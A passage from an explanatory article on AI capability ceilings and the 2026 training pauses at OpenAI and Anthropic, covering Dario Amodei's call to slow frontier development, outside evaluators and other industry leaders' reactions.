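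A laboratory that wanted to use such systems under a capability ceiling would have to stop making them more capable. One contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* identifies this as the main difficulty for plans to build defences with AI, since developers would have to stop at a system that could do research on its own but was not yet much better than people.

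The pauses of 2026 show that laboratories can stop some of their work, at least briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. That hold ended on 28 August, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. Pausing was a sacrifice for companies in a race, but these pauses were responses to security problems and lasted weeks, whereas a programme of alignment research under a capability ceiling might need years. Each company could also decide for itself when to resume.

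On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more deliberate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

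Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive, suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports that the American president rejected further guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI's shared commitment is therefore to admit outside evaluators, who could warn that a laboratory was about to leave the window but have no power to keep its competitors inside it.
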